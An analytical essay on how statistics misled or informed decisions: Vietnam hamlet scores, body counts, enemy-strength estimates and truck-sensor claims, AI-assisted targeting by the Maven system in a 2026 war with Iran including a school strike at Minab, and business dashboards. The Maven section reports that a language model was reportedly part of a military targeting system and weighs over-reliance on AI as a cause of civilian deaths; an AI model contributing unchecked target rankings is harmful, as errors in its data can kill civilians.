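*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin 2017) reconstructed the calculation from the surviving manuals and memos. The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, called submodels, each on a topic such as enemy military activity or public health. For each group, it began by treating the five grades as equally likely, then revised the odds by Bayes's rule after each answer, as Cyberstride did with its hypotheses about factories. This required a table for every question, giving the probability of each answer in an A hamlet,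 a B hamlet and so on.

For a made-up group of two questions, the adviser answers that guerrillas entered the hamlet once or twice at night during the month and that the hamlet chief sleeps at home.

| Grade | Chance of one or two night visits | Chance that the chief sleeps at home | Product | Probability of the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 points) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 14.8% |
| B (4) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 38.9% |
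| C (3) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 37.0% |
| D (2) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 7.4% |
| E (1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.9% |

Dividing each product by the sum of the products, 0.54, gives the probabilities in the last column. Weighting the points by these probabilities gives an expected score of 3.57, which the computer would round to 4, a B.

If whoever wrote the table had put the chance of night visits in an A hamlet at 0.05 instead of 0.10, the score would be 3.46 and the grade a C, though nothing in the hamlet would have changed. The method also multiplies the probabilities of the answers, which treats the answers as independent evidence. If the chief sleeps at home because the guerrillas rarely come, the method partly counts the same fact twice.

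The real probabilities came from a survey of field officers, who were told that they had "been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". Dell and Querubin found that the officers' answers varied widely. The designers discarded any that lay more than two standard deviations from the mean and averaged the rest. The new system therefore moved the subjective judgement from the advisers to these officers. The judgement was now applied consistently, and anyone with the tables could inspect it, but the probabilities could still be wrong.

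After rounding, the computer combined the 19 scores two or three at a time, in several stages. For two scores, it took the average and rounded down. Rounding down at every stage could lower a hamlet's result by a whole grade. For example, scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3 average 4, but pairing 5 with 4 gives 4, pairing 4 with 3 gives 3, and combining those results gives 3.

The facts still came through the same people. David Donovan, a former adviser, wrote in a memoir that overworked officers delegated the questions or answered them in haste, and inflated their answers over time to feign progress. Dell and Querubin accept that haste was probably common but doubt that inflation was, because scores tended to fall over the years they studied.

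### Control and violence

*The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009) uses HES data to examine how violence against civilians depended on who controlled a place. Insurgents killed selected people mainly where they had strong but incomplete control. South Vietnamese and American forces used indiscriminate violence mainly where the insurgents were dominant. Both kinds of violence were less common in the most contested places.

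On the 1967 form, a hamlet earned an A for military incidents if it had none. But incidents can also be rare where neither side is strong enough to identify its enemies or drive them out, so a commander who watched only the number of attacks could have mistaken a contested hamlet for a secure one. The researchers could tell the two apart because the files recorded control and violence separately, although both records came from the same reporting chain.

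### How rounding revealed the effects of bombing

The air force planned its weekly bombing missions using the later scores, the positions of friendly troops and enemy movements. The effect of such bombing is hard to measure. If bombed hamlets had more guerrillas afterwards, the reason may be that planners chose hamlets where the insurgency was already growing.

Dell and Querubin found a way round this in the rounding. A hamlet whose unrounded scores fell just short of a threshold was practically the same as one that just passed it, but planners saw a lower grade. Their method had five steps:

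1. They recalculated the unrounded scores, which the computer had never printed or saved. The answers were on tapes that survived because of a lawsuit against IBM, and the probability tables were in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. With these they could reproduce every rounded score on the tapes.
2. They measured how far each hamlet's 19 scores were from the nearest combination that would have changed its overall grade.
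3. They took each hamlet the first time it came close to such a threshold, and checked that those just below and just above had been alike beforehand.
4. They confirmed that hamlets just below were more likely to suffer bombing in the next quarter.
5. They divided the later difference in outcomes by the difference in bombing.

The fifth step can again be shown with invented numbers. Suppose that bombs fall near hamlets just below the threshold in 30 per cent of months, and near those just above it in 20 per cent. Later, 43 per cent of the hamlets just below the threshold have a guerrilla squad in the village, compared with 40 per cent of those just above. The bombing rate differs by ten percentage points and the share with a squad by three, so each extra point of bombing raises that share by 0.3 points.

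The actual estimates compare no bombing with the average amount during the period:

| Outcome | Change in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The village has a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27 |
| The Viet Cong's political branch is active | +25 |
| The Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| The local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Children have access to a primary school | −16 |
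| People take part in non-communist organizations | −13 |

The first of these is very large, since only 38 per cent of observations had a guerrilla squad. Bombing strengthened the insurgency.

The estimates assume that the score affected hamlets only through bombing. Dell and Querubin found no sign that commanders used it systematically to send ground or naval forces. They also found no effect at the thresholds during a 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated scores but nobody sent them to planners. This strongly supports the estimates, because if the thresholds had happened to separate different kinds of hamlet, a difference should have appeared in the pilot too.

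Public opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers and military records collected by other staff gave similar results. This matters because most of the outcomes come from the HES itself, and advisers might have answered differently after an air strike. The rounding design also avoids a problem in an earlier study by Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), which had also found that bombing increased insurgent activity. That study used the level of activity in July and August 1969 to predict bombing in September, but earlier activity could have affected later activity without any bombs.

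The results apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a low grade. The effects may have been different where planners had detailed intelligence about an important target and would have bombed it whatever its grade. The main bombing measure also includes artillery fire, though the authors think air strikes account for the results.

The score and the bombing also formed a loop. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made further bombing more likely. Unlike a thermostat, this loop made the error grow. Better reporting would not have stopped it, because the score already correctly showed that security had worsened. Somebody needed to ask whether the bombing was the cause, but nothing in the score prompted that question.

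### Good data for research, poor guidance for commanders

Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2023), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, asked whether a better scoring rule was possible with the data available at the time. They kept the system's structure and used a program to search for new tables for combining the scores, with a limit on the risk of making things worse for some groups of hamlets. The new tables rated most places as more secure than the original tables had, and gave more weight to economic and social conditions and less to military ones. The original system's rounding down at each stage would help explain its lower ratings.

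Their test covers the last three months of 1969, when the air force struck 1,024 of the 1,954 regions in their data, and assumes the scores were already in use. If the pilot that Dell and Querubin describe included those months, the scores cannot have influenced the strikes, and new tables might not have changed anything. The result is better evidence of how the original tables weighted hamlets than of how many lives new tables would have saved.

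The same files could mislead commanders and still be useful to these researchers. If every adviser graded half a letter too high, trends over time and comparisons between thousands of hamlets would still be right. But the percentage that Komer defended would be too high, and an officer deciding about one hamlet could be badly wrong about it. Researchers could also spend years checking individual answers against other records and throwing out doubtful ones, while a planner allocating a week's missions had only a single digit for each hamlet.

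## Body counts, truck sensors and AI targeting, checked against other evidence

Hamlet scores measured pacification, but the American command in Vietnam had two other large aims: to kill communist soldiers faster than their side could replace them, and to destroy the trucks that carried supplies south through Laos. In both cases, the forces carrying out the attacks also counted the results. Historians can compare these claims with other officials' estimates of how many soldiers the enemy still had and how many trucks North Vietnam imported.

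### McNamara and the things that were easy to count

McNamara learned statistical management in the Second World War, when he used it to help run Army Air Forces operations. As defense secretary, he wanted briefings full of figures and remembered them unusually well. But he may get too much of the blame for how officers measured the Vietnam War. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a history of that war's statistics, points out that military briefings stayed heavily statistical long after he left.

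American and South Vietnamese efforts, such as hamlets fortified or goods delivered, were the easiest things to count but poor evidence of who was winning. In 1964 American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons each month. A Vietnamese naval officer recalled that the patrols then went where boats were most crowded instead of where they were most likely to find the enemy. The patrols were gaming the measure, even if they reported their searches accurately.

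Senior officials also wanted the figures to show progress. In October 1963 State Department analysts argued that the war was going badly, using the kind of statistics McNamara trusted. He was furious and asked the secretary of state to make sure nobody did it again, but by December he was admitting the analysts were right.

### Why enemy deaths became the main measure

*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) contrasts Normandy in 1944, where commanders could follow the war on a map, with Vietnam, where holding ground no longer showed that an army was winning. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, gave General William Westmoreland, the American commander, several goals for the year, including securing more of the population. But Westmoreland thought he had to wear down the enemy's forces first. Washington had also ruled out a large ground invasion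 of Laos or North Vietnam, so attrition was one of the few ways left to win.

The strategy depended on a simple sum:

enemy strength next month = strength this month + new soldiers − losses

Suppose the enemy adds 10,000 soldiers a month and loses 8,000, so its army grows by 2,000. If American units overstate those losses by half and report 12,000, the army appears to shrink by 2,000. A losing month for the Americans then looks like a winning one, because the result depends on a small difference between two large numbers, neither of which anyone knows well.

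Daddis shows that the US Army tried to measure pacification and the training of South Vietnamese troops as well as body counts, a fair correction to the common story that body counts were its only measure of success. But only enemy losses could show whether attrition was working, and the command also used them to judge its officers.

### What the generals thought of the body count

Headquarters pressed unit commanders hard for high body counts, and a low count could keep an officer from being promoted. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled that someone would radio after a battle to ask for the body count. If he said he did not know, the caller would tell him to make one up, and he would eventually say 250 to be rid of the question.

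In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had become a political scientist, sent an anonymous 60-item questionnaire to the 173 army generals who had held commands in South Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. Jones (2026) reports that 64 per cent completed it. Of these, 61 per cent chose "often inflated" to describe the body count, and 55 per cent called the kill ratio, which compares enemy losses with one's own, a "misleading device to estimate progress".

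That means about 68 generals thought the counts were often inflated. Even if everyone who did not reply trusted the counts, the share would still be 39 per cent of all 173. The generals had little reason to invent this complaint about an army they had helped to lead. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one as writing that many commanders sent false reports "to prevent their own relief", meaning their dismissal. But the survey measured opinions, so it could not show how large the exaggeration was.

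The total may still have been nearly right. *The War in Numbers* argues that fewer than half of communist soldiers' deaths happened where their opponents could count the bodies. Disease killed many, shells and bombs killed others in places nobody inspected, and survivors carried off some of the dead. These uncounted deaths roughly equalled or outnumbered the invented ones. The United States claimed to have killed 851,000 communist soldiers between 1965 and 1972. Vietnam later reported 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing for the whole war, though these round numbers are probably estimates too.

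War on the Rocks also defends the overall count, which it puts within 15 or 20 per cent of the truth, but for a different reason. It says that artillery and bombing caused more of the counted deaths than infantry patrols did, and that officers assessed those deaths more carefully. It is hard to see how officers could have done so if *The War in Numbers* is right that they could seldom inspect the ground afterwards. Errors that happened to cancel out therefore better explain why the totals agree.

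That kind of luck does not help a commander who wants to know which battalion fought well or whether to repeat last month's operation. He needs the count from a particular battle, and that is where people made up numbers.

### The dispute over enemy strength

An estimate of the enemy's remaining strength could have tested the body count. If American forces were killing soldiers faster than the communists could replace them, the estimate should have fallen. But Westmoreland's own headquarters produced the estimate, and large parts of it were hardly estimated. In May 1966 the headquarters listed 112,760 irregulars, meaning guerrillas and village militia, and it kept that exact figure for the next seventeen months while units went on reporting enemy deaths.

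By May 1967 Westmoreland's intelligence chief, Joseph McChristian, had better figures, which would have roughly doubled the count of political cadres and raised the count of guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, and stopped him from issuing them. CIA analysts, who did not answer to Westmoreland, pressed for higher numbers at a series of conferences that summer. Even the lowest figures the military analysts could defend pointed to a total well over 400,000, while the official total, already in the newspapers, was 297,000.

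McChristian's successor, Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters "will not accept a figure in excess of the current strength figure". Westmoreland and his deputy, Creighton Abrams, suggested leaving the militias out. The next two monthly summaries show the effect:

| Month in 1967 | Official total | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| September | 295,840 | Old categories |
| October | 235,852 | More guerrillas and support troops, but no militias or political cadres |

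The total fell by 60,000 in a month when the estimates for the categories that remained had risen.

The change could be defended, since part-time militiamen were not soldiers in the ordinary sense. The political scientist James Wirtz has argued that the dispute came from different definitions of a combatant. The historian Edwin Moïse rejects this in an annotated guide to the controversy, though he has also written a book on one side of it. His case is stronger, because the headquarters also undercounted regular troops, whose status as combatants nobody disputed. It estimated that North Vietnamese units in the South had 55,744 men on 31 January 1968, as the Tet offensive was beginning. By July it admitted that the January figure should have been 93,501.

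*The War in Numbers* suggests that an honest count might have led officials to take warnings of the offensive more seriously. It also says the hamlet ratings, though flawed, were probably more realistic than the body count or the strength estimates.

The public learned most of the details much later. In 1982 CBS broadcast a documentary accusing the command of distorting its intelligence, and Westmoreland sued for libel. The trial, in 1984 and 1985, made many documents and sworn testimony public. Moïse finds the documentary right about the distortion but wrong to imply that President Johnson did not know about it, since he seems to have known a good deal.

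### How Igloo White found trucks

The sensor network in Laos depended much less on officers' honesty, since nobody had to fill in a form to record a passing truck. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, the air force's official history, describes a chain with five links:

1. Aircraft dropped strings of sensors beside roads that analysts had already found. Acoustic sensors hung by parachute from the treetops and picked up sounds from as far as a kilometre away. Seismic sensors buried themselves in the earth and detected tremors. In 1972 the commonest seismic type cost $619.
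2. The early sensors broadcast continuously until their batteries died. Later models could count tremors in silence and report the total when an operator asked, or switch on a microphone so that he could listen.
3. Aircraft circling out of range of the guns relayed the signals. The usual plane carried 15 to 22 people, so the air force tried replacing it with a small aircraft that an operator on the ground could steer by radio, though a pilot still sat in each one in case the radio link failed.
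4. At Nakhon Phanom air base in Thailand, computers and analysts combined the signals with maps and other intelligence to work out where a convoy was and where it was going.
5. At night the centre could direct jets to map coordinates on the road ahead of the convoy. The crews released their bombs by radio navigation, often without seeing a truck.

The fifth step required a prediction, because even real-time sensor data showed only where the trucks had been. In an invented example, a convoy sets off three sensors 500 metres apart at 9:00, 9:02 and 9:04. At that speed, 15 kilometres an hour, it should reach a crossing 5 kilometres past the last sensor at 9:24. If the drivers slow to 12 kilometres an hour after the last sensor, bombs timed for 9:24 will fall while the trucks are still a kilometre from the crossing.

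Crews bombing this way mostly saw flashes in the dark. General Slay of the air force said he did not think anyone could prove that the technique had "killed a single truck". Gunships had better equipment for finding trucks at night, including infrared detectors, but their slow speed put them in danger. In the last dry season, anti-aircraft missiles drove them away from the busiest parts of the trail.

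### How the North Vietnamese deceived the sensors

A North Vietnamese general, Dinh Duc Thieu, believed his troops could tell when an aircraft was planting sensors, because it dived at a shallower angle than a bomber and what it dropped seemed to fall more slowly. The troops could then search for the sensors and destroy them, or reroute the trucks. Nalty adds that they may have played recordings of truck engines to the sensors.

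A recording of truck noise could draw bombs onto an empty stretch of jungle, and the attack would be logged as a response to real traffic. Using several kinds of sensor together made this harder, because a recording would not set off seismic sensors. In 1971 the air force parachuted in 44 detectors that responded to the electrical ignition of petrol engines. These agreed with nearby acoustic or seismic sensors about 80 per cent of the time, although lightning also set them off and they missed diesel trucks. The test only compared sensors with each other, so it could make analysts more confident that a truck had passed, but not that a bomb had hit it.

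The drivers also learned the air force's timetable. Day patrols landed in the late afternoon, when ground crews changed shift, and convoys ran before the night patrols arrived. By January 1973 a truck could drive the length of the trail under a canopy of vines, cut branches and potted plants, coming into the open only to cross streams.

The larger difficulty was that sensors could monitor only the roads the Americans knew about. The network may eventually have had 12,000 miles of roads and trails, and every dry season American surveillance found parts of it that nobody had suspected. When a string of sensors fell silent, the trucks might have stopped or moved to a road without sensors, and the sensor data could not show which.

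### Forty-six thousand trucks

The air force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over four dry seasons, from 1968 to 1972. More than 19,000 of those claims came from the 1970–71 season, and stricter criteria later reduced that season's total by 1,500.

American intelligence estimated that North Vietnam imported fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, or fewer than 18,000 in total. Even after the correction, the claims for 1970–71 come to about as many trucks as the country imported in those three years. Yet North Vietnam launched a conventional invasion of the South in the spring of 1972.

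The two numbers are not quite comparable because a mechanic could repair a damaged truck and a second crew could hit it and claim it again, so 46,000 claims need not mean 46,000 trucks. Imports also rose in 1971, when Hanoi ordered as many trucks from the Soviet Union alone as it had received from all countries the year before. Nalty thinks Hanoi was more likely stocking up for the invasion, since most of the Soviet trucks arrived well before it began and imports of every kind had nearly tripled. Defenders of the claims could instead take the orders as replacements for trucks the bombing had destroyed.

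The import figures show that the claims were far too high as a measure of trucks permanently lost, but these comparisons do not give the true number destroyed. Nobody could walk the trail to count the wrecks, and analysts had little more than tallies of explosions.

### Did the bombing slow supplies?

The campaign's defenders argued, without relying on the truck count, that bombing had limited how much reached the South and so how hard the communists could fight there. General William Momyer, who had commanded the air force in Vietnam, held this view. Thomas Thayer, who had run a Pentagon office that analysed the war, agreed with reservations. He thought the strikes had probably imposed a ceiling on enemy activity, "but it was pretty high".

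Thayer's figures explain why it was high. Of every 100 tons that North Vietnam imported, about 5 started down the trail and more than 3.3 arrived. The North therefore lost less than 2 per cent of its imports on the trail, to bombing and all other causes. It could replace these losses by sending more trucks, which its allies paid for. George Keegan, who had headed air force intelligence in Vietnam, said that he had not expected much of the campaign and that it had worked about as he expected. He thought air power could impede no more than perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the enemy's logistics.

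Herman Gilster, a wartime air force analyst, made the most careful defence of the bombing campaign. He calculated that the cargo getting through peaked in the 1969–70 season and fell sharply in the next two. He suggested that North Vietnam may have invaded in March 1972 because its stockpiles in the South were about to run too low for an attack.

This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If the communists had not attacked in 1972, the air force could have said that bombing had starved them of supplies. When they did attack, Gilster could say that bombing had forced them to. He also accepted that the North could fight well on small deliveries, because it chose when to fight. In a later book of case studies, Gilster wrote that his own supply estimates gave "little solace" to those who believed that bombing could deny an enemy supplies over the long term.

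Nalty concludes that the campaign only inconvenienced the enemy, at a cost of over $2 billion for surveillance equipment, guided bombs and modified aircraft, plus about $200 million a year to run. That seems right about the outcome of the war, though "inconvenienced" would be too mild a word for what happened to the drivers and labourers on the trail.

### Maven and the first day of the war on Iran

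On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to choose targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a program that combines data from many sources, identifies the most important targets and helps to choose weapons for them.

The data include satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports more than 150 other feeds. The software links the data about a place, marks the place as a possible target and ranks it by priority with the others. The ranking rule is not public. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was reportedly part of the system. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said a human makes the final decision.

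NDTV reports that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that it helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which is one every 86 seconds. Checking each target for ten minutes would keep seven officers busy around the clock. It is possible to assign that many, and much of the checking could have taken place beforehand, so the pace alone does not show that nobody had time to check.

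### The school at Minab

That day two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 120 children.

The building was once part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's parallel armed force. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated the building from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence service, still listed it as a military target.

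Press reports, nearly all from anonymous officials, give several explanations:

- *Old intelligence.* Within two weeks of the strike, Ali and Stewart (2026), in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, and reporters at other newspapers had heard this from people who knew of the preliminary inquiry. It is the best supported of the explanations.
- *A lost correction.* An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote a note saying so. The note was in a program with no link to the official target database, and it never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this from the Los Angeles Times.
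- *Ignored warnings.* Three sources told CNN that officials had disregarded repeated advice to verify old intelligence again before using it, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts.
- *Too much reliance on AI.* Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review gave Bloomberg this as one of several contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes the report under a headline that goes well beyond it.

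The New York Times reported that the images in use were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, roughly four years after the wall went up. The wall should have been visible in them, so their age alone would not explain the mistake.

Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Some outside evidence supports the company. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported former military leaders as saying that the base would have been on a list of fixed targets that American officers had compiled over decades and military lawyers examined. They said people would also have reviewed it in the day or two before the strike. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target. Amodei said in June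 that he did not know what role, if any, it had played.

A program that ranks targets from a database repeats the database's mistakes, much as a Soviet planning computer would have calculated correctly from a steelworks' false figure for coal. If the record called the school a naval building, the software could have worked as designed and still put the school on the target list. This defends the program but not the way people used it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI turned the faulty intelligence into a decision faster and left fewer chances to verify it. That is plausible for a thousand targets in a day. But if Semafor's sources are right about the final review, there was still at least one chance to catch the error, though what the reviewers looked at is not public.

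No official finding has settled any of this. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March, and members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, senior officials intended to hold the report back until after the November elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). Newsweek found that the report was still unpublished on 26 November. By mid-October, the government had not publicly admitted carrying out the strike, though Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that it had.

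### Who could have checked in time

An independent check can improve a decision only if it arrives first. In these four cases the evidence outside the reporting chain differed in when it existed and who could use it:

| Reported fact | Who else had evidence | When |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy dead in one battle | The communist side | Too late, if ever |
| Enemy strength in 1967 | CIA analysts | About six months before Tet |
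| Trucks destroyed in Laos | Analysts who estimated imports | After each season's strikes, but before the next season's |
| A naval building at Minab | Anyone with satellite images who knew it was a target | Years before the strike |

The CIA had the standing to challenge the strength estimates and did so early enough, but the challenge failed because Westmoreland's headquarters still controlled the official number and could choose what to include in it. The import estimates could not help a pilot on a given night, but his commanders could have used them each summer to see that the season's claims were too high. The air force tightened its criteria once, which removed about 8 per cent of one season's total.

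The outside evidence was best at Minab, where the school's play area was visible on Google Earth. But outsiders who could have recognized the school did not know it was on a target list, which was secret because an enemy who read it would move. Only someone with access to the list could have compared it with the imagery, and the analyst who noticed the change in 2019 could not correct the database from the program in which he or she wrote the note.

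A false truck claim could be corrected a season later without harm to any occupants, since the truck did not exist, but no correction after a missile strike can help the people it killed. Finding the mistake could still have protected others if officers had used those first hours to recheck every old entry on the list before the next day's strikes. It is not publicly known whether they did.

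## Field studies of performance dashboards in firms and public services

Half a century before Cybersyn, executives at the American chemical company DuPont were running their businesses from a room of charts, set up in 1919 a few steps from the executive committee's offices. According to Hagley's *The DuPont Company's Chart Room* (2015), the charts showed each business's sales, expenses, earnings, assets and return on investment, with ten years of history, monthly figures and forecasts. By 1950 there were 350 charts, which staff rolled in front of the committee on a monorail.

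Return on investment let the committee compare explosives with paint. Donaldson Brown had devised the measure in 1914, as Hagley's *The Father of ROI* recounts. Accountants usually split it into two parts:

earnings ÷ investment = (earnings ÷ sales) × (sales ÷ investment)

Suppose a paint business earns $10 on sales of $100 with $50 invested. Its profit margin is 10 per cent and its sales are twice its investment, so its return is 10 per cent × 2 = 20 per cent. An explosives business that earns $20 on the same sales with $100 invested also returns 20 per cent (20 per cent × 1). If either return falls, managers can see whether the margin or the ratio of sales to investment fell, and so whether to look at costs and prices or at idle equipment. Officials in Vietnam could not trace a hamlet's letter grade to its cause in this way.

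DuPont kept the chart room until the early 1970s, when its chief executive replaced the charts with printed booklets. Fifty years of use suggests that executives found the figures useful, although it does not show that the room raised profits. Brown later moved to General Motors, which adopted many of DuPont's financial methods but apparently never had a chart room, so the measures and regular meetings probably mattered more than the display.

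### Two early critics of management information

DuPont's charts followed the business month by month. In the 1960s consultants and computer makers promised a "total" management information system that would give every manager current information about the whole firm. Haigh (2002), in *Lost In Translation*, traces part of the idea to SAGE, the American air-defence network, which displayed data on screens as it arrived. A 1965 advertisement for Univac computers promised managers that they could follow every activity "on an absolutely current basis".

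John Dearden, an expert on financial control at Harvard, argued in *Myth of real-time management information* (1966) that senior executives had little use for up-to-the-minute figures. They spend most of their time on budgets, appointments and long-term plans, which yesterday's sales seldom change. One test is to ask what a manager would do differently if a report came today instead of at the end of the month. An airline booking clerk needs current information to know whether a seat is still free, but the airline's president usually does not. The historian Thomas Haigh points out that enthusiasts who held up the booking system SABRE as a model for management ignored this difference. Dearden did accept that computers could help with logistics, where orders, production and stocks affect each other from day to day.

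Random variation is another reason fast reports may not help. If daily sales vary by about 10 per cent around their average, the average of *n* days' sales has an uncertainty of 10/√*n* per cent. If demand then falls by 2 per cent, it takes 100 days before the fall is twice the uncertainty. Splitting the same sales into hourly figures would not reveal the fall any sooner, and might tempt the executive to react to noise. Carter (1984), in *The Cost of Management Information*, cites a classification in which faster information improves some decisions, makes no difference to others and hinders the rest.

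The operations researcher Russell Ackoff (1967) argued in *Management Misinformation Systems* that managers suffered less from a lack of relevant information than from too much irrelevant information. He had seen a daily stock report of about 600 pages going from desk to desk. He therefore thought an information system should mainly filter and condense.

To find out how far a text could be shortened, Ackoff and his colleagues took four research articles that experts considered above average and four that they considered below average. Writers cut each article to two-thirds and to one-third of its length just by deleting words, and also wrote an abstract. Students then sat exams set by the articles' authors. For the good articles, students who read the one-third version did about as well as those who read the full text, while those who read only the abstract did worse. For the poor articles,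 students who read only the abstract scored highest. Only 16 students took part, each reading four articles, with two students per version, and Ackoff called the sample too small for general conclusions.

Asking managers what they want to know is an unreliable way to choose which information to keep. When an oil company asked its marketing managers what affected sales at a service station, they named almost 70 variables. Researchers added about half as many again and produced an equation that used 35. Another team predicted sales more accurately from one variable, the traffic passing the station. Ackoff concluded that designers should first build and test a model of the decision to find out what information the decision requires. He also wanted the system to record the predicted result of each decision and compare it with what happened, so that managers would get feedback on their judgment.

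More communication can make things worse. Ackoff gave a simplified account of a department store where the sales department set prices and asked for enough stock to cover the highest likely demand, because running out would hurt its results. The purchasing department's results depended on how quickly stock sold, so it bought only enough for average demand. Each time one department learned what the other had done, it adjusted, and the planned stock shrank again. If this had continued, the store would have bought and sold nothing. The store stopped the two departments from communicating, though giving them compatible measures would have dealt with the cause.

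Ackoff's best evidence came from a company division that had spent about $2 million on a computerized stock system and wanted to replace it with one costing several times more. He checked about 30 overstocked parts against the old daily reports. For more than half of them, the program was using the maximum stock level as the reorder level, so it kept ordering parts when the shelves were nearly full. By his rough calculation, the system cost almost $150,000 a month more than the clerks it had replaced. The managers could have asked the same questions, but they felt incompetent to judge a computer.

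Haigh found no record of any major company completing a total system in the 1960s or 1970s. *The Totally Integrated Management Information System in 1960s Sweden* surveyed Volvo, Saab and two other Swedish companies and found a similar gap between the idea and the practice. In *Putting judgment back into decisions*, a study of one large organization, Greiner, Leitch and Barnes (1970) found that informed managers relied more on qualitative criteria than on the computer's performance indexes. Managers who used more subjective information also agreed with each other more, but this may be because they were talking to the same people.

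Smaller systems did better. Rockart and Treacy (1980), in *Executive Information Support Systems*, studied 20 companies with computer systems for senior managers, most of which the companies considered successful. The researchers had looked for companies already committed to such systems, so they could not show how often the systems failed. At the conglomerate Northwest Industries, six top executives got access to more than 70 standard reports in January 1977. By February the chief executive, Ben Heineman, was demanding more analysis than the system could do, because he wanted to explore new questions and the reports were fixed. His case contradicts the view that top executives will not use computers, but it fits Dearden's argument about speed, because the company figures in Heineman's database were monthly.

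### Cybersyn's software in firms and in Uruguay

After the coup in Chile, Espejo moved to Britain, where his students at Aston University helped turn Cyberstride into Cyberfilter, a program for microcomputers. In the mid-1980s he founded Syncho, with Beer as chairman, to install the program. Clients included the plastics division of the German firm Hoechst, Hydro Aluminium in Norway and 3M's European business. Espejo recalls that these clients wanted some help choosing indicators but were most interested in understanding how their organizations worked as a whole.

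Espejo had helped run Cybersyn and was now selling this kind of advice, so he was not a neutral judge of what clients valued. His clients also had their own programmers, so they would have bought from him what they could not do themselves, however good the software was. He gives no figures for false alarms or money saved, so Cyberstride's accuracy is still unknown.

The software's most prominent user was Julio María Sanguinetti, the president of Uruguay. When he took office in March 1985, after twelve years of military rule, the presidency owned no computers. In Cuadernos de Beauchef's *Nostalgia del futuro* (2021), the engineer Víctor Ganón recounts that he wrote to Beer proposing a real-time system for the government, and that Beer replied he had been waiting twelve years for such a letter. They called the project URUCIB.

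At a meeting in July 1986, President Sanguinetti went through his favourite indicators from a folder of central bank statistics. They included milk deliveries to the national dairy cooperative, bus tickets sold in Montevideo, cattle slaughtered and cement used. He said he had colleagues to study money and finance, but as a politician he wanted to know how people were feeling. The indicators were only indirect signs of that, since people may take the bus because they can no longer afford petrol. But dairies and bus companies had little reason to falsify the figures, because he was not using them to judge the companies' performance.

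Beer wanted every index to come from production flowcharts, as in Chile. Ganón's team thought this left out customers and markets, and added financial data and the president's own choices. After his fourth visit, in late 1987, Beer asked to be called a consultant instead of co-director and predicted that the project would take many years. The team finished it in August 1988 and delivered it to the president that October. The system used computers at every stage, so it could show him what had happened the day before.

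Sanguinetti used the system until he left office in 1990, and his successor, from the rival party, used it throughout his term. The governments of Argentina, Nicaragua and the province of Buenos Aires took copies, and Nicaragua's was still running in 2005. This is a much better record than Cybersyn's, but the account comes from the project's director, who describes no decision that the system improved.

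Espejo was impressed by URUCIB but thought it had lost the purpose of the Chilean design by becoming an information system that could no longer balance power between the government and companies. That seems right, because its alerts went automatically to the computer in the president's management centre. The Chilean plan included a waiting period in which a state company could solve its own problem first. Ganón mentions none in Uruguay, so it does not seem to have been part of the plan there.

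### A randomized trial in Indian textile plants

The best evidence that measurement can help comes from factories much like the mills in Cybersyn. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in 20 plants run by 17 cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai, with 14 plants in the treatment group and 6 in the control group. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant, then four more months at the treatment plants helping managers adopt 38 practices that were standard in American, European and Japanese factories.

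Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year compared with the control plants, and quality defects fell by 43 per cent. Firms were randomly assigned to receive the extra help, so the difference cannot be explained by better managers choosing to adopt better practices. The study included only 17 firms, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, and the result applies most directly to large family firms whose owners were willing to take part.

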